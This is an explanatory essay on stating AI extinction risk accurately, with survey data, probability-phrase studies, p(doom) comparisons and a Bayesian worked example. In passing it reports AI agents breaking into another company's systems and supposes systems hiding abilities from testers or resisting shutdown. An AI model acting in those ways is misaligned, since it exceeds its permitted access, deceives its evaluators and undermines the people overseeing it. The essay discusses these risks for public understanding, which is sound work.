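The survey can't show how much of this came from exaggerated messages, since young people also have good reason to worry about the climate itself. People who agree that "humanity is doomed" also haven't always given up. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries about both their climate anxiety and their behaviour. People who saw more information about the effects of climate change tended to be more anxious about it. More anxious people had worse mental wellbeing in 31 countries,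 were more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways in 24, and were more likely to take part in activism in only 12. Anxiety was linked to distress more consistently than to activism, though it may not have caused any of these differences.

There is much less evidence about AI. Forbes reported in 2025 that fear of AI had led a few students to leave Harvard and MIT, including one who doubted they would live long enough to graduate. Some left to work on AI safety, so fear hadn't made them fatalistic. Nearly all the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, so widespread fatalism also seems unlikely.

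A few people may become hostile. In November 2025, several months before the attack on Sam Altman's house, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside because of an alleged threat from someone who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence. Two incidents are too few to show whether exaggerated warnings are more likely than accurate ones to lead to threats.

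Accurate warnings can cause distress too, and that isn't enough reason to withhold them. But exaggeration causes additional distress that the evidence doesn't justify.

### Is one mistake always worse?

Sencer and Millar write that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. This is often true of precautions. In 1976, the government vaccinated people against a virus that did not spread, and about 450 of them developed a rare illness. If the virus had spread and there had been no vaccine, tens of thousands of people could have died. The argument is even stronger for extinction, because nobody could correct an underreaction afterwards.

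It works less well as advice about what to say. Overstating the risk of extinction could contribute to extinction if it led people to ignore a later warning or adopt a policy that made matters worse. We don't know how likely this is. The evidence that one person's exaggeration discredits other speakers is weak, and the glacier error seems to have done little lasting damage. But that error was one paragraph in a long report whose main conclusions were sound. A campaign whose central claim proved false would have fewer sound claims left to support its credibility.

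The British government's handling of BSE shows that a government can act cautiously without exaggerating the risk. It banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in 1989, when its advisers still thought human infection very unlikely. It could have told the public its reason for the ban, which was that the danger was probably remote but would be very serious if the experts were wrong.

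## How can a severe and uncertain risk be stated accurately?

In 1989, British experts judged that BSE was very unlikely to infect people, but they didn't give a probability. One official might have taken "very unlikely" to mean one chance in a thousand and another to mean one in five. They would have wanted very different precautions without knowing why they disagreed.

Speakers can avoid much of this confusion by giving a number along with the words and saying exactly what the number refers to. Separating what people have observed from what they infer or guess also helps. Researchers have tested the use of numbers fairly well, though not in warnings of extinction. The rest of the advice relies mostly on professional judgement.

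### What people hear in "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

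Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%. They had first tried 11 phrases, but decided that such fine distinctions implied more precision than the evidence allowed. They also wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never to add an adjective such as "serious" to it. Some analysts liked the table, but others laughed at it or thought it gave language a bogus precision. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of how intelligence staff understood such terms. The staff generally agreed about "probable" but disagreed a lot about many other terms.

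People still warn about AI in vague terms. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader could take this to mean a 2% chance within five years, and another a 40% chance within months.

The IPCC gives a numerical definition to each phrase it uses for probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, measured how far readers' interpretations differed from those definitions. The researchers showed 223 volunteers sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also look up the definitions, and the others saw a numerical range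 beside each phrase.

| Phrase | IPCC's definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When phrases for very high or very low probabilities appeared without numbers, readers interpreted them as closer to 50% than intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If a speaker thinks the chance of extinction is 5% but only calls it "very unlikely", listeners may therefore think it is one in three.

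Awkward sentences may explain part of this result, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. Readers may also have different expectations when they read a sentence about extinction than when they read one about the weather.

Letting readers look up the definitions helped only slightly. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped more, but 41% of readers' best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 53% without the numbers.

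*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers to the phrases brought their readings closer to the IPCC's definitions.

Better definitions of probability phrases would still mislead most readers, so it is safer to print the number. Budescu and colleagues derived new definitions from the way Americans ordinarily use the phrases, then checked them against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of those answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

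### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers may fear that giving a range will make them look ignorant. In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third had no range but said that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

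Across the three topics, people who saw only a single figure rated their trust in it at 4.52 out of 7. Those who also saw a range gave it 4.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read the vague sentence gave it 3.51.

The researchers then combined four experiments. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and did not detectably change trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and in its producers by 0.21. In another test, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside it noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

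People may prefer a range because it shows how far off the number could be, while the phrase "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. People who trust a number slightly less after learning that it is uncertain are reacting sensibly.

These figures all described the present or recent past, but extinction warnings are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) included a forecast in an experiment with 2,309 British adults during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source, even though its upper end was nearly three times its lower end.

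Admitting uncertainty didn't increase trust in any of Kerr and colleagues' experiments. A speaker who gives a range will probably not lose much trust or gain any.

The ranges in these experiments came from data and statistical models, whereas estimates of extinction risk come from people's judgement, and the highest are hundreds of times the lowest. The research supports saying "between 1% and 20%" rather than "we are very uncertain", but it can't show how listeners would react to a range that wide.

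### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

A number can still mislead if people don't know what it measures. Evan Hubinger said that AI could kill all humans and that the chance of extinction within a decade is over 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines these statements and leaves out the decade. Read literally, the headline gives a more than 10% chance that AI is *able* to kill everyone, which is different from a more than 10% chance that it will.

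*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects other estimates from AI researchers. The table compares two of them with figures from Axios and a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes extinction | None | None |
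| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None | None |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None |
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None |

Budescu and colleagues advise speakers to define the event as precisely as possible, because readers can disagree about what counts as the event as well as how likely it is. If AI systems held all the power but people lived comfortably, that might count as disempowerment, but it wouldn't be extinction. Someone could reasonably put the probability of disempowerment at 40% and extinction at 1%.

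Williams's 70% is the risk if nobody intervenes, so it doesn't account for the chance that governments will act. Suppose there is an even chance that they will, and that this would cut the risk to 10%. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Someone who quotes the 70% without its condition makes the forecast sound much worse than it is and leaves out its most hopeful part.

Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, so every figure is somebody's judgement. According to Axios, researchers inside a laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside take it as a safety warning. "My best guess is about one in ten" is more accurate than "there is a 10% chance", because it makes clear that the number is a judgement.

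Rounding can also mislead. The lowest answer in the survey by Kestin and Soares, "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", grouped an impossible event with a 4% chance that everyone dies, which would be a grave danger.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the question in the table. Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some gave much higher figures. Similarly, if eight people said 5% and two said 60%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16%. "The typical researcher said 5%" and "researchers said 16% on average" are both true, and a campaigner could choose whichever suited the argument. It is fairer to give both figures and explain why they differ.

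The answers also depended on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. That should be less likely than the same outcomes from AI for any reason, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. People who answer an unfamiliar question with a specific number may not have a definite belief about it.

### What experts say now

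The 2023 survey is useful as history, but AI systems have since become far more capable. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a November 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer a probability of extinction from this opinion about policy, because one researcher might want a slowdown due to a 1% risk while another might oppose one despite a 20% risk.

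The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent probabilities from a panel of AI experts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks by 2030.

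| Catastrophe caused by AI | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Nearly any AI disaster that killed everyone would also meet this definition, so the experts' estimates for extinction should be no higher than these and are probably lower. Hubinger's estimate is therefore far above the panel's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives the less severe catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050, while Hubinger gives extinction more than twice that chance in less than half the time.

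We can't tell from these numbers who is right. Hubinger works with the newest models and may know things the panel doesn't, and the panel answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But people who already fear extinction are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a safety researcher's estimate isn't typical. A speaker who cites either estimate should give the panel's figure and mention that some researchers inside the laboratories, including Hubinger, are much more worried.

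### Choosing the period

If the risk is constant, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1.05% a year, because a 90% chance of surviving ten years requires a chance of 0.9^(1/10), or about 98.95%, of surviving each year. The same formula gives the chance over any other period.

| Period | Chance of extinction at the same constant risk |
|---|---|
| One day | About 1 in 35,000 |
| One year | 1.05% |
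| Ten years | 10% |
| Thirty years | 27% |
| Eighty years | 57% |

All five figures describe the same risk, but "1 in 35,000 today" sounds negligible, while "57% in your child's lifetime" sounds like a prediction that the child will die this way.

People can easily misjudge which of two estimates is higher if they ignore the period each one covers. Hinton's estimate, as newspapers reported it in December 2024, was 10–20% over thirty years. If the risk is constant, that is about 3–7% over ten years, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" for the next decade.

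These conversions rely on a constant risk, and the risk from AI may not be constant. If the danger begins only when someone builds a system that can outwit its developers, the risk might be close to zero this year and high in the year the system appears. An average of 1% a year would then overstate the risk now and greatly understate it later. The expert panel's medians for rapid progress imply an average of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, though it may be that nobody on the panel had exactly that pattern in mind.

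A speaker should normally quote an estimate for the period its author chose. Multiplying a ten-year estimate to cover a lifetime adds an assumption the author may not share. A speaker comparing two dangers can fairly use the same period for both. Otherwise, the period should suit the decision. A legislature considering a law that will take five years to come into force needs to know the risk before and after that date, which a single figure for the century doesn't show.

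### Rules from people who do this for a living

Michael Blastland and colleagues (2020) set out five principles in *Five rules for evidence communication*:

- Inform, don't persuade.
- Offer balance, but not false balance.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate people against misinformation, by explaining likely misunderstandings before they meet them.

The trust experiments by van der Bles and colleagues directly support the third rule, at least for numerical ranges. Three of the five authors also worked on those experiments.

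Campaigners will find the first rule hardest, because they want to persuade. But they can describe the danger separately from what they want done about it, so that someone who opposes the proposed law can still rely on the description. For balance, they can report how opinions are distributed, since interviewing one alarmed researcher and one dismissive one would suggest an even split, whether or not there is one. They can also prevent likely misunderstandings by explaining that someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction thinks humanity will probably survive, and that the danger comes mainly from future systems.

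Peter Sandman, a consultant who has spent decades advising organisations on how to talk about risks, recommends telling people about a terrible but unlikely outcome and saying both how terrible and how unlikely it is. He compares an audience to someone on a seesaw. If officials stress only that a disaster is improbable, worried people will dwell on its severity, and if officials stress only how bad it would be, people will start to think about how improbable it is.

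The seesaw is a plausible account of how people react to a speaker they don't fully trust, but it doesn't fit every case. In L'Aquila, an official told residents there was no danger, and some believed it and stayed indoors.

Sandman also recommends giving people something to do, which fits the research on fear appeals. And he wants officials to admit beforehand that a warning may be a false alarm, then explain afterwards why they gave it. If a group says there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster by 2036 and none happens, it could say: "We thought this probably wouldn't happen, and it didn't. We were right that systems would learn to hide their abilities from testers, but wrong about how quickly they would improve."

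| Method | How well tested |
|---|---|
| Put a number beside a phrase such as "very unlikely" | Well tested, on statements about the climate |
| Give a range instead of a vague admission of uncertainty | Well tested, on statistics and one short-term forecast |
| Say that the recommended action works | Well tested, mostly on health advice |
| Define the event, period and conditions | Mostly professional judgement |
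| Give severity and probability together | Mostly professional judgement |
| Explain a false alarm afterwards | Mostly professional judgement |
| Separate observation, inference and conjecture | Professional judgement |

A little indirect evidence supports defining the event. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a specific rise in sea level. The vagueness of the first event may have caused this, but the two sentences also differed in other ways.

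### One claim written three ways

Kent gives an example of how to separate facts from guesses. An officer reports that photographs from a spy plane show an airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is close to an indisputable fact. The officer infers that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, because all the aircraft on it are military. The officer adds that the other country will probably lengthen the runway. That is closer to conjecture, since the country may not have decided yet, and then nobody can know.

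The same distinction can help someone who wants to tell the public that AI could cause extinction. An understated version might be:

> Like any powerful technology, advanced AI may pose some risks, and its developers are working to manage them.

Every word of this is defensible, but a reader would never guess that anyone fears extinction, or that some of the developers' own safety researchers do. An overstated version might be:

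> AI has already escaped human control, and experts say it will kill everyone within ten years.

This treats one break-in by AI agents as a permanent loss of control. It also turns a disputed probability into a certainty that experts share, although even Hubinger's estimate leaves survival as the more likely outcome for all the sentence shows. An accurate version takes longer:

> AI could kill everyone, and nobody knows how likely that is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which OpenAI had not intended. We think far more capable systems would be harder to control. If developers lost control of one, it might kill everyone, but nobody has built such a system, so every estimate of the risk is a judgement. In a survey in spring 2026, the typical expert gave a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050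 if AI progresses slowly, and a 5% chance if it progresses rapidly. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. We want governments to require independent tests of the most powerful systems, which would catch some dangerous systems but not all.

| Part of the statement | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| AI agents broke into another company's systems | Observed |
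| Experts gave these estimates | Observed, but only as a fact about their opinions |
| More capable systems would be harder to control | Inferred |
| A system beyond human control might kill everyone | Conjecture |
| The chance is 1%, 5% or over 10% | Judgement, based partly on conjecture |

The second and last rows are easy to confuse. A survey can show that experts believe there is a 5% chance, but it doesn't measure the chance itself.

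Speakers who have their own estimate should add it. Someone who puts the risk at 30% but quotes only the survey understates their own view, and listeners may feel misled when they find out.

A post or placard needs a shorter version, such as "AI could kill everyone. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and we want independent tests before companies release more powerful systems." This omits the numbers but is consistent with the longer version.

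### What would change the estimate?

A speaker can also say what evidence would make them more or less worried. Their estimate of the risk might reasonably rise if AI systems resisted attempts to shut them down outside of tests, or if independent testers found that more capable models hid their abilities more often. It might fall if several generations of much more capable systems behaved reliably, and if researchers showed they could detect deception in models that other researchers had secretly trained to deceive.

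Suppose, using invented figures, that a speaker thinks there is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2036. The speaker also thinks a serious case of an AI system resisting shutdown has an 80% chance of occurring by 2030 if that loss of control is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If such a case occurs, the estimate rises under Bayes' rule to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If none occurs by 2030, the estimate falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%.

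If the appearance of a warning sign would raise a speaker's estimate of the risk, its absence should lower that estimate. A speaker who announces both estimates in advance lets the public check whether they are following the evidence.

Forecasts of smaller disasters offer another check, because people will survive to compare them with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 35% among the general public. Neither such an event nor a decade without one would prove whether extinction was coming.
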